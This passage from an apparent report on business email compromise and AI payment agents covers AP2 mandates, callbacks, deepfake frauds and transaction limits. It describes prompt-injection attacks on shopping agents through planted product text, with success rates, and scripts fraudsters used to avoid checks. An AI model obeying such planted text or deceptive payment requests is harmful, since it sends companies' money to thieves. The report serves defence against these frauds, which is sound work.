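Suppose these limits are 60 and 15 minutes. If a report comes out at 10:00 and Jane withdraws the agent's permission at 10:01, the agent could still pay until 10:15. High-risk payments, including those to a new payee or a changed account, need a live answer.

Banks don't generally accept these credentials, as Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge, so the company would need special software between its systems and the bank. Anyone who could still pay through the bank's website would bypass all six steps.

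### What a deceived agent can do with a valid mandate

If the director's mandate gives standing permission for any supplier payment under $50,000, a thief can still trick her agent into sending $48,000 to his own account, and every signature will be valid.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in the mandate to cap the damage, because the merchant and the payment companies check them with ordinary software. This works well if the limits are tight. If the mandate limited only the amount, the director could still lose almost $50,000. A list of approved accounts would stop the thief unless he could get his account onto it.

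It also requires someone to fill in the limits. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for purchases with the user present, leaves them out. AP2's software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty. This matters less when the user reads the final basket before approving it, but developers often start from sample code, and some will presumably not add the missing limits.

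Louck and colleagues then attacked shopping agents by planting text in product descriptions. They tested Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models, the type that AP2's sample agents use by default:

| What the planted text made the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment details | 90% |
| Build a basket that didn't match what the user had seen | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or the product's lineage | 73.3% |

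The first attack worked because the agent looks up payment methods by email address, and the planted text gave it someone else's address. The attack happens before any mandate exists, so a mandate's limits can't stop it.

The third attack is the closest to BEC. Like a false notice that a supplier's old account has closed, its text contained no instructions and didn't contradict anything the user had said. It succeeded to some extent on all 17 Google models tested. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so training can probably help a lot, but Louck and colleagues found no reliable way for a buyer to tell which models are resistant. Price and general capability didn't predict resistance.

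An earlier test is weaker evidence. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), Debi and colleagues manipulated a shopping agent's product rankings in 100% of attempts and got it to reveal another account's data in 20%. According to Louck and colleagues, the test consisted of only ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes.

Some of these attacks are simple to prevent. Louck and colleagues wrote software that stops the agent from choosing whose payment details to look up and compares each line of the basket with the listing the user saw. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. It couldn't block the third, because the expensive product was genuine and the basket matched its listing, so it asks the user to confirm any spending she hadn't authorised. For a changed bank account, the director would have to confirm an account number she has probably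 never seen.

Aviv and colleagues looked at the newer version of AP2 more broadly and listed 48 threats, rating eight of them high-risk in at least one type of setup. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system. They assumed throughout that attackers couldn't forge signatures or swap one mandate for another, so better cryptography wouldn't fix these problems.

### Turning what she meant into fields

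The director's earlier instruction to "sort out the new bank details before Friday's invoice" includes no account number or maximum amount and leaves unclear whether the agent may pay. To turn it into a mandate, the agent has to supply the missing details and decide whether payment is allowed, and it may take the account number from the thief's email.

South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's words into strict rules for the user to review, because they don't think plain language is precise enough to enforce by itself. In their example, a user lets an agent work on the files for one project but keeps it out of the financial folders, and the model turns this into a list of what the agent may and may not open. They recommend listing resources such as folders and accounts rather than tasks, because ordinary software can check whether an account is on a list but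 can't easily check whether an agent has "sorted out" something. They admit that users can miss subtle mistakes in the translation and that planted text could influence the model doing the translating.

A payment mandate has only a few fields, so it is easier to review than a long access policy, but the director still has to read it. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start approving them without looking. A signature given without reading is as valid as any other, and it may leave the company worse off in a dispute because it appears to prove that the director agreed.

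Blackburn and colleagues propose letting the agent make routine payments alone and having the software ask a human only about unusual ones, such as those with a new payee, a changed account or a larger amount. They argue that delegation would be pointless if a human had to confirm everything. This seems right, and the software would ask the director about the $48,000 request because the account had changed. It would help if the screen showed the old and new account numbers side by side, with a warning that they differ, since few people know a supplier's account number by heart.

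Even a director who reads carefully can't tell from the screen whose account it is. Blackburn and colleagues say their system doesn't remove the risk of an authorised person being deceived about the beneficiary. The supplier has to confirm the account, either with its own signature or through another channel.

### Adoption and evidence in 2026

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, where two working groups are continuing its development as a standard. The US standards agency NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for agent checkouts. Two other widely used standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. According to Zhou and Zhang, both cover authentication and broad permissions but don't tie an agent's authority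 to a specific operation, such as paying one invoice.

Public use of AP2 seems to have been limited. Aviv and colleagues couldn't find a complete public deployment to test, so they built their own, and AP2's sample agents use mock payment services. The attack rates therefore come from test systems, where researchers could try as often as they liked and no bank was looking for fraud.

None of these studies reports losses from real payments made with mandates, or compares fraud at companies that use them with fraud at companies that don't. The case for mandates rests on their design, which is decent evidence that a narrow mandate would block a changed account or a second payment, since ordinary software can check both exactly. The protocol tests didn't measure how often directors would sign narrow mandates, or how often they would approve a thief's account on their phones.

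## Does calling back work, and can it survive AI agents and cloned voices?

A mandate can show that the finance director approved an account number, but the supplier still has to confirm that the account is its own. The simplest way to get that confirmation is callback verification, which most companies say they already use. It requires no new software and works whether a person or an AI agent wrote the request.

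### How to make the call

Suppose the accounts clerk has the agent's email about the $48,000 invoice and the supplier's new bank account. A sound callback has five steps:

1. The clerk pauses the payment and leaves the supplier's record unchanged.
2. The clerk finds a phone number in a record older than the request, such as the signed contract.
3. The clerk asks for a named person who the company already knows handles the supplier's accounts.
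4. That person states the new account number, and the clerk compares it with the one in the email.
5. The clerk logs the time, the number dialled, the person's name and the answer, and only then releases the payment.

The age of the record matters because a thief can send a false phone number weeks before he sends a false account number. If the director's agent updates her contacts, it may save the false phone number.

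The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and a thief with access to its mailbox has replaced the account number in its email with his own. If the clerk asks "Did you send us new bank details?", the supplier will truthfully say yes. If the clerk reads out the thief's number, a busy bookkeeper at the supplier may confirm it without checking. The clerk will discover the fraud only if the supplier reads the number from its own records.

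A callback works because the thief has to control two channels. Breaking into the supplier's mailbox doesn't let him answer its phone. His overall chance of getting past the check is roughly:

chance of success = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

Here *s* is the share of requests for which the clerk skips the call or makes it badly, and *c* is the thief's chance of beating a proper call. If *s* is 20% and *c* is 2%, the thief succeeds 21.6% of the time, almost entirely because of skipped or badly made calls. Halving *c* reduces this only to 20.8%, while halving *s* reduces it to 11.8%. Better detection of cloned voices would lower *c*, so on these assumptions it would help much less than getting clerks to call properly more often.

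### How often do companies call, and does it help?

AFP (2026), the Association for Financial Professionals, surveyed 465 people who manage company cash and bank accounts, mostly in January 2026, for its annual *Payments Fraud and Control Survey*. Of their organisations, 94% verify transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. Among the eight measures against BEC in the survey, this one had the best ratings:

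| Measure | Organisations using it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank and contact details | 96% | 58% |
| Rules against starting payments on the strength of an email | 91% | 53% |
| Passcodes that only the two parties know | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

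These ratings are people's opinions of their own procedures. A treasurer whose staff make every call and who has had no losses can't tell whether the calls prevented any. Comparing companies in the survey can't settle this either, because only about 28 of the 465 lack a callback procedure.

The 94% also reflects what companies' policies say more than what their staff do. One respondent described an accounts department that phoned to confirm a customer's new bank details, but used the number in the fraudulent email. The company avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the right account, and the second bounced because the thief's account couldn't accept wires. At another company, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and asked for a change of account, and someone entered the new details before the treasury department could confirm them.

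Public audits describe similar lapses. In 2025, Baltimore's inspector general reported that the city had sent about $1.5 million to someone posing as a supplier, after accounts staff approved new bank details without properly verifying the request. The city recovered a little under half. Such audits show which step staff missed, but auditors investigate losses, so they rarely see cases where someone skipped the call and no money was lost.

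AFP also asked which department discovered the fraud. Treasury was the most common answer, given by 83% of organisations with attempted fraud and 55% of those with actual fraud. The answers don't show how treasury discovered it, which could have been through a phone call, a bank's alert or a routine look at the statement. The report also gives a success rate of 20 in every 100 attempts, but doesn't explain how it was calculated. The same passage gives 20% as the share of affected organisations that recovered none of their money, which is a different measure, so the success rate is best ignored.

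Insurers have better records of losses. Coalition, a US cyber insurer, reported an average loss of about $185,000 on its 2024 claims for fraudulent transfers, 46% less than the year before. But this average doesn't separate customers who called back from those who didn't. Many insurers make a callback a condition of cover for this kind of fraud, which is some evidence that they expect it to help, though the condition also gives them a reason to refuse claims.

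There seems to be no controlled study of callbacks, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Many companies already send their own staff fake phishing emails. They could also send fake requests to change bank details, then record how many clerks call, which number they use, and whether they ask for the account number. That would at least measure *s*.

### Arup: a meeting in place of a call

Several of the largest recent frauds included something that felt like a callback. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the company's finance chief in the UK, about a secret transaction. According to Hong Kong police, the employee at first suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video meeting where the other participants, who appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, were all deepfakes (AI-generated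 imitations of real people).

The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office. That check was in effect a callback, but it came after the money was gone. The video meeting offered no independent evidence because the scammers had arranged it, and anyone who can send a false email can include a meeting link.

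### Fideuram: the right person, already deceived

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026 its chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that a caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the instruction by phone. The chairman knew the lawyer and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then supplied the account details, and Fideuram sent about €95 million abroad.

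*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on a Milan court's seizure decree. The article is a weaker source than Reuters, and some of its sums differ. According to Williams, the chairman noticed that the chief executive's number wasn't the one he knew, but the familiar tone and references persuaded him. The impostor insisted on secrecy, saying a leak would ruin the acquisition of a foreign bank. The false lawyer had the chairman sign a confidentiality agreement.

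The scammers also sent a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's head of finance, posing as Fideuram's own chief executive. They told him that the chairman would soon ask for urgent, confidential transfers, and the real chairman then did.

This is a problem for the usual advice to call the person who gave the instruction. If the head of finance had called the chairman on a trusted number, the chairman would have sincerely told him to pay. One of them needed to call Intesa's real chief executive, and none of the three accounts mentions either man doing so. The same problem arises when a director believes a false supplier notice and passes it on through her agent.

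The first transfer left on 23 February, the day of the first message, and the last four left on 25 February. According to Williams, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money had warned Fideuram by then, but il Giornale credits Fideuram's internal controls with raising the alarm. Reuters' figures show about €53 million as recoverable and some €36 million as still missing, which leaves a few million unexplained.

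### The $129 million case: a script against checking

In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with defrauding companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the total as $129 million in its headline and "more than $100 million" in its text. What the department calls "super intelligence" is called artificial intelligence in the indictment. The group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. Police in Spain and the UK arrested the men between June and September. US requests to extradite them are pending, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

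*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on the indictment to describe the group's method. On 8 October 2024, an employee at a New York investment bank received an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal. It came through an electronic signature service and included a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. The group typically followed such an email with a call in the chief executive's cloned voice, sometimes with a cloned image, and then passed the employee to the "lawyer", who supplied the bank account. The lawyers' names belonged to real people at real firms, so an employee who searched online would have found them.

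Prosecutors say that one defendant kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call". The caller was to explain that secrecy mattered more than usual because the target company was publicly listed. If an employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the agreement, the scripted answer was "not yet". An employee who believed this would have thought that consulting anyone meant breaking a legal promise to the chief executive.

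The deception worked on the New York employee, who authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped the transfer. Brinsa notes that the indictment doesn't include the reason. A bank in Rhode Island allegedly lost about $2.68 million to the same deception a month later.

| Fraud | What took the place of a callback | Reported call to a known number before paying | Result |
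|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | A video meeting that the scammers arranged | None | About $25 million sent |
| Fideuram, 2026 | An incoming call from the "lawyer" | None | About €95 million sent, over half recovered |
| New York bank, 2024 (alleged) | A lawyer named in the scammers' email | None | Back office stopped $2.85 million |
| Rhode Island bank, 2024 (alleged) | The same routine | None | About $2.68 million lost |

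These cases are better evidence of how scammers avoid callbacks than of how often callbacks fail, since there is no report that anyone made a proper one. All of the scammers supplied a false second source and demanded secrecy. Wells Fargo lists a request for confidentiality as a warning sign of BEC. A company could go further and tell its staff in advance that no confidentiality agreement forbids the callback, whoever asks for secrecy. Brinsa adds that the company has to support an employee who holds a payment, even if the caller turns out to be the real boss.

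### Why a cloned voice doesn't defeat an outgoing call

People are poor at recognising cloned voices. In experiments that Barrington, Cooper and Farid published in 2025, listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a clone as fake only about 60% of the time. Cloning has probably improved since. A clerk who relies on recognising the director's voice has little protection.

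A proper callback relies on the phone number rather than the voice. A thief who rings the clerk can sound like anyone and can often fake the number on the screen. But if the clerk calls the number already on file for the supplier, the phone rings at the supplier. To answer it, the thief would have to take over the number, divert its calls or get into the supplier's phone system, and imitating the bookkeeper's voice doesn't help him do any of those.

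Some thieves take over phones. Of the organisations that told AFP about fraud through company mobiles, 36% had received texts from a compromised device whose number they knew. That figure doesn't measure how often a thief could have answered a voice call to such a number, but it's a reason to call a company's switchboard rather than one person's mobile when verifying large payments.

Many companies make phone calls through an app that uses the same password as their email. If a thief has that password, calling the director through the app is no longer an out-of-band check, because the thief has access to both the email and the app.

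Wells Fargo suggests agreeing on a spoken code word with business contacts. This helps if a thief has the phone but doesn't know the word. It also lets a clerk test an incoming caller, though calling back is safer. The word should stay out of email and shared notes, since an agent that can search them could find and reveal it.

### Letting the bank compare the name with the account

Banks can do part of the supplier check automatically. The payer enters a name and an account number, the payer's bank sends both to the receiving bank, and the receiving bank replies that they match, nearly match or don't match. If the payer enters the supplier's name with a thief's account number, the payer sees a warning before the money leaves.

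The UK's largest banks introduced this check, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, publishes yearly losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into making a bank transfer. Its "invoice and mandate" scam category is the closest to the supplier swindle, but it also includes private customers.

| Year | Invoice and mandate scams | All authorised push payment fraud |
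|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £124 million | £354 million |
| 2019 | £115 million | £456 million |
| 2020 | £69 million | £421 million |
| 2021 | £57 million | £583 million |

Losses to invoice scams halved between 2019 and 2021, as expected if the name check worked. Other transfer frauds grew over the same period, so a general decline in fraud can't explain the fall. But the pandemic changed how companies traded and paid, and banks had adopted a code on refunding victims in 2019, which gave them a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments. Some criminals may also have moved to scams in which the name doesn't matter. These figures are the best before-and-after evidence for any check in this section, but they can't show how much of the fall the name check caused.

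Dutch banks began checking names earlier, in 2017. SurePay, which sells the Dutch service, has reported an 81% fall in fraud through domestic transfers, but its figure has no comparison group. In the euro area, banks have had to offer a free name check on ordinary and instant transfers since 9 October 2025. Companies may opt out when they submit many payments in one file, as many do to pay suppliers. Australian banks began introducing a similar check in mid-2025. Both schemes are new, and fraud losses vary so much from year to year that one year of data is weak evidence of their effect.

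A name check also doesn't help when the scammer chooses the payee's name. According to Williams, Fideuram's transfers went to companies with names like "Goldspring". If those companies held the accounts, the check would have reported a match. A thief posing as a supplier can register a company with a similar name, or write that the supplier's parent company now collects its payments.

An AI agent could easily accept that last explanation. After submitting the payment and seeing the "no match" warning, it may find the thief's story about the parent company in the same email thread and go ahead with the payment. The payment software should send the warning to a person and block the payment until the clerk has phoned the supplier.

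### When the agent answers the callback

A phone call is better than an email, which the director's agent may answer, but companies now use AI agents to answer phones too. A clerk who calls the number already on file for the supplier could reach a voice agent that reads out the bank details from the supplier's customer system. If a thief has changed those details, the agent will confirm the wrong account. This is why the third step requires speaking to a named human.

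Emailed codes have the same weakness. Many services treat anyone who enters the code as the account's owner, but an agent that can read the mailbox can copy the code into the form without the owner ever seeing it. The code then shows only that the person or agent who entered it had access to the mailbox, which the clerk already knew.

NIST's current guidelines on proving identity at login, SP 800-63B-4, exclude email from out-of-band authentication because a password alone may be enough to open a mailbox and because others can intercept or redirect mail. The guidelines cover people logging in to services, so they don't directly govern a clerk checking a payment. But the same reasoning applies, and it is stronger when an agent is involved, because the agent can read the mailbox all day with permission.

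Text messages aren't necessarily safer. If the director's texts also appear on the laptop where her agent works, the agent may see the code there. Any confirmation the agent could have produced alone is no evidence that the instruction came from the human.

The clerk may need two separate calls, because the director and the supplier can confirm different things:

| Case | Calling the supplier on an old number | Calling the director on a known number |
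|---|---|---|
| Forged supplier domain | Exposes the false account | May fail, because she may believe the email |
| Lookalike supplier address | Exposes the false account | May fail for the same reason |
| Hijacked supplier mailbox | Exposes the false account, unless the thief controls the phone too | May fail for the same reason |
| Hijacked director's mailbox | Exposes a false account | Exposes an instruction she never gave |
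| Deceived agent | Exposes a false account | Exposes a request she knows nothing about |
| Agent misreads or exceeds a real instruction | May fail, because the account may be genuine | Exposes the misunderstanding |

The supplier's answer matters most when the bank account has changed, but only the director can confirm a payment to the usual account that seems odd in some other way.

### Asking on a second screen

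Phoning the director about every payment would annoy her, so companies may prefer to send an approval request to her phone. As with a signature, her approval should cover the payee, account number and amount shown on the screen. European rules already require something similar for most online payments, where the bank has to show the payer the amount and payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. Approving payments on her phone protects the director from a deceived agent on her laptop only if the agent can't also control the phone.

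People don't always read the second screen. AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a simulated online bank that texted customers the details of each transfer along with a code. About a fifth of attacks succeeded when the attacker had changed at least five digits of the account number, and about three-fifths succeeded when he had changed only one. In these cases, participants copied the code without comparing the details carefully. A real thief can't usually get an account number one digit away from the supplier's, so the rate a company would face is probably closer to one-fifth.

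Claude and ChatGPT show their approval prompts in the same app where they work. These prompts help catch misread instructions, because the user sees what the agent is about to do. They help the clerk much less, because the clerk never sees them and a thief with the director's login can approve the action.

Users can also start approving prompts out of habit. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably fine and the figure doesn't show how often users approved one they should have refused. In separate research, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have swapped one kind of supervision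 for another. That is reasonable when a programmer can undo a mistake, but less so when a director approves a wire transfer, which is usually irreversible.

Rare frauds are particularly hard to notice. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that resembled a search of airport luggage, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Suppose that one payment request in 5,000 is false and that the director reviews 20 a day. She would see a false one about once every 250 working days. The experiment suggests that she would be more likely to miss it than if false requests were common, although it didn't test payments.

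NIST's guidelines partly take this into account. They don't accept a notification that only asks the user to tap "approve", and they require the user to carry a code from one device to the other. That makes a reflexive tap harder, but the 2008 experiment showed that people can copy a code without reading the text beside it. Asking only about unusual payments, as Blackburn and colleagues propose, would probably work better, because the director would see few enough requests to notice each one. She could also type the last four digits of the account number in the supplier's contract, which she can't do by habit.

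### What a callback costs

Suppose that a company phones about every payment request, that one request in 5,000 is false, that each call takes ten minutes and that the clerk's time costs $40 an hour. A call then costs $6.67, and the company spends:

5,000 × $6.67 ≈ $33,000 for each false request it meets

The mean loss in BEC complaints to the FBI was about $123,000 in 2025, so the calls look cheap. But the comparison flatters them, because that mean covers frauds that victims reported, and most of those had succeeded. Some false requests would fail without a call, because the clerk would notice the address or the bank would stop the payment. The expected saving is closer to:

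saving = chance the fraud would otherwise succeed × share that calls stop × loss

If 30% of false requests would otherwise succeed and calls stop 90% of those, the saving is 0.3 × 0.9 × $123,000, or about $33,000, so the company roughly breaks even. It does worse if its typical loss is below the mean, which is likely for a small firm, or if false requests are rarer than one in 5,000. Only the mean loss is a measured figure, and the calculation leaves out the supplier's time and any late payments.

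Callbacks cost far less if the clerk makes them only for new payees and changed accounts. Suppose these make up one request in 20 and include nearly all of the false ones. The clerk then makes 250 calls for each false request instead of 5,000, at a cost of about $1,700. The saving is still about $33,000 on the same assumptions, so callbacks would pay for themselves even if they stopped only one in ten of these frauds.

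An AI agent could make the calls for less than $6.67 each. It would need to take the phone number from a record that neither it nor incoming email can change, and it would still have to reach a person at the supplier who reads out the account number. The calling agent should be separate from the one that asked for the payment and have no access to the original email, so that it never sees a thief's claim that the supplier has a new phone number.

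## How much do transaction limits, holds and second approvals save?

Even a company that requires mandates and phones its suppliers will sometimes believe a thief. Transaction limits and holds reduce the loss without identifying who sent the instruction. A second approver, who usually looks only at payments above a certain amount, gets another chance to spot the fraud.

| Control | Example | What can still go wrong |
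|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Nothing above $10,000 | Many payments just below $10,000 |
| Cap on the total | $25,000 in any 24 hours | A loss of $25,000 every day until someone notices |
| Cap on the number | 20 payments a day | 20 large payments |
| Hold on new payees and changed accounts | The payment waits 24 hours | Nobody questions it during the wait |
| Second approver | Another person must agree above $25,000 | The same false story convinces both people |

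### The most a thief can take

Call the cap on each payment *c*, the number of payments possible in a day *n*, and the number of days before someone notices the fraud *d*. Then:

largest possible loss = *c* × *n* × *d*

If the company caps each payment at $10,000, allows 20 payments a day and takes two days to detect fraud, it could lose $400,000. Adding a daily limit of $25,000, with the same cap on each payment, reduces the worst case to $50,000 over the two days.

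The hardest part to estimate is how many days the fraud will go unnoticed. In a supplier fraud, the payment looks normal to the company that made it, and the real supplier may not complain until the invoice is overdue. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes companies that learned of the fraud from late payment notices. If that takes 30 days, a daily limit of $25,000 allows a maximum loss of $750,000. Few thieves would get that much, since they would have to keep inventing believable invoices.

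How much a daily limit saves also depends on how the bank or software counts a day. If the total resets at midnight, a thief can take $25,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $25,000 ten minutes later. A running total over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

### Why agents need one shared total

A clerk entering payments by hand might manage 20 in a morning and would probably start to get suspicious. An agent could submit 500 in a few minutes. If the company's only limit is $10,000 per payment, those 500 payments could total $5 million, and noticing the fraud the same afternoon would be too late to stop them.

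Thieves already do this when they control a bank account directly. The FBI reports that some account takeovers involve 50 or more simultaneous ACH payments to different accounts at several banks. Fifty payments of $10,000 would move $500,000 before anyone had read the first alert. A $25,000 limit on total payments would stop the third one, however fast the agent or thief works.

The daily limit has to cover all of a company's agents together. Five agents with separate $25,000 limits can lose $125,000 a day, and one false supplier notice in a shared mailbox might deceive all five. Agents also need to reserve money from the shared limit before paying, as in the system that Blackburn and colleagues describe. Otherwise, two agents could spend the same allowance at once.

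### Brazil's limits at night and on new phones

Several countries have imposed limits or holds on whole payment systems, which gives some idea of how these controls work beyond a single company's internal policy. Most of these rules protect consumers.

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. Because the money arrives within seconds, Pix attracted robbers as well as scammers. Kidnappers made people send money from their phones, and PYMNTS's *Brazil Limits Pix Payments Amid Kidnapping Spree* reported that such kidnappings rose by nearly 40%. In 2021 the central bank responded by limiting the total that could leave an account at night to R$1,000, or about $185. The limit applied between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. to payments between individuals, including sole traders, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Banco Central divulga limite de movimentação no Pix*.

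Since November 2024, individuals have also been limited to sending R$200 per payment and R$1,000 a day from a phone or computer they haven't registered with their bank, according to the Central Bank of Brazil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). A thief who has stolen a password but not the phone can therefore take little.

It is hard to tell how much either limit has saved. Duarte (2025), in a presentation for the central bank, put the rate at six or seven frauds per 100,000 Pix payments, which would be about five million frauds among the almost 80 billion payments in 2025. That single rate dates from after the limits took effect, so it can't show how they changed the fraud rate.

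Duarte also reported that in 97% of cases users had believed a false story and sent the money themselves. A limit on new devices does little to protect them, because they are using their own phones. The figure may be so high partly because the limit works, since a thief who gives up after seeing a R$200 cap is not counted as a fraud case. BEC more closely resembles the cases in which users sent the money themselves, because the clerk who pays a false invoice is normally logged in from the usual computer.

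Under another Brazilian rule, a bank that receives a Pix payment it suspects is fraudulent can block the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates. Until September 2025 the rule covered only individuals' accounts, but it now covers companies' accounts too. This extension is useful against BEC because a thief posing as a supplier may well collect the money through a company.

### Singapore's cooling-off periods

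Singapore tightened its rules after a wave of phishing against bank customers in late 2021. Banks had to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the part of a banking app that approves payments, according to The Paypers' *MAS to fight internet banking fraud with stringent measures*. They also had to consider a cooling-off period before changing a customer's contact details. During 2022 they lowered the default online transfer limit to S$5,000 or less, under rules in *Additional Measures to Strengthen the Security of Digital Banking* (2022) by the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Association of Banks in Singapore.

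Singapore's seven largest retail banks added a hold on 15 October 2025, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025). If a payment would bring the total over the past 24 hours to more than half of an account's balance, the bank either rejects that payment and any later ones or holds them for 24 hours. The rule covers only personal accounts with at least S$50,000, and the banks count each account separately, so someone with S$160,000 spread evenly over four accounts gets no protection from it.

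Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in 2025, to S$913.1 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. In the first half of 2026 they were again 17.9% lower than a year earlier. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%, compared with 14.4% for all scam cases, as one would expect if the hold were stopping large thefts. But the police figures don't separate the hold's effect from that of other measures. Over the same months, the police cut off 47,500 phone lines linked to scams, the government ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonators, and courts began sentencing scammers to caning.

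BEC losses rose instead, nearly tripling from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, while cases rose from 156 to 262. The hold doesn't cover company accounts, but I would be wary of using companies as a comparison group to conclude that it works. BEC losses fell significantly in 2025 (Malay Mail, 2026), although companies had no such hold then either. With so few cases, a few very large thefts can also swing the total.

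Companies that copy the Singapore hold should change how it ends. The bank releases a held payment after 24 hours without any action from the customer, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). A clerk who believed a false invoice would therefore let the payment go through. The real supplier may not complain for weeks, so a day's wait achieves little unless someone uses it to phone the supplier. A company's software should cancel the payment at the end of the hold unless the clerk has recorded that call.

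### Britain's power to delay a payment

UK banks normally have to complete payments within fixed times, but since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take up to 72 hours longer over a suspicious one (CMS, *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*). The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must use the delay to decide whether to pay (HM Treasury, 2024).

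Unlike the consumer rules in Brazil and Singapore, this power can help companies. But it covers only sterling payments within the UK (Evans and Patel, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, 2024), so it doesn't apply to international wires. Banks also don't have to use it (FCA, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, 2024). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2024) noted that small and medium-sized businesses could agree with their bank to opt out.

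UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers the first full year of the power and counts business victims separately:

| Authorised push payment fraud | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, personal customers | £399.0 million | £500.8 million |
| Losses, businesses | £84.9 million | £75.6 million |
| Business cases | 6,617 | 7,504 |
| Payments in those business cases | 10,995 | 14,165 |

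Some of these business cases are purchase, investment and romance scams, which have little to do with BEC. Without them, business losses fell from about £55 million to £46 million, or 17%. The number of remaining cases, which include false invoices and orders from fake chief executives, fell by only 4%. The number of payments rose by 11%, so the average payment shrank from about £10,800 to £8,100. Banks may have stopped more of the large payments, or thieves may have split their demands to avoid attention.

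They can't show whether the power to delay made the difference, because in the same month the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to refund many victims of transfer fraud, including very small businesses, up to £85,000. That gave banks a strong reason to stop suspicious payments by any means. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined the refund policy and put the reduction in losses at £73 million a year, with about 35,000 fewer cases, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026).

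UK Finance's total, by contrast, rose by 19% in 2025, but UK Finance counts scams differently. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* explains that Frontier Economics dated each scam by the day of the payment, while UK Finance uses the day the bank closed the claim. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger companies, which the refund rules leave out. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* acknowledges that some fraud may have moved to payments outside those rules.

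Since October 2025, the EU's 2024 Instant Payments Regulation has required euro-area banks to let customers, including companies, set their own limit on instant payments, either per payment or per day. It is too early to tell how this has affected fraud.

A company can copy most of these rules for its own agents:

| Rule | Payers it protects | Version for a company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's night-time limit | Individuals and sole traders | No payments outside office hours |
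| Brazil's limit on new devices | Individuals | A low limit for a newly installed agent |
| Singapore's 24-hour hold | Personal accounts | A hold on unusual totals, cancelled unless someone confirms |
| UK power to delay | Companies too, for sterling payments within the UK | Ask the bank how it uses the power, and don't opt out |
| EU customer-set limits | Companies too, for instant payments | A limit that the agent's login can't change |

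### How much money do banks recover?

Holds are valuable partly because stolen money becomes harder to recover as it moves. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money, and the FBI follows the money to a second account when it can. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 incidents, 326 of them international. The incidents involved $1.164 billion, and the team got $679 million (58%) frozen.

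A typical BEC victim can't necessarily expect to recover 58%. The 3,900 incidents cover all types of fraud, including a growing number of tech support scams and account takeovers. They are also a tiny share of the roughly one million complaints the FBI received that year, and the money involved equals about 6% of all reported losses. Banks can freeze money only if it is still in an account they can find, so the team presumably acts mostly for victims who reported quickly and knew where the payment went. The 58% is also a share of the money rather than of the victims, so a few large successes can raise it.

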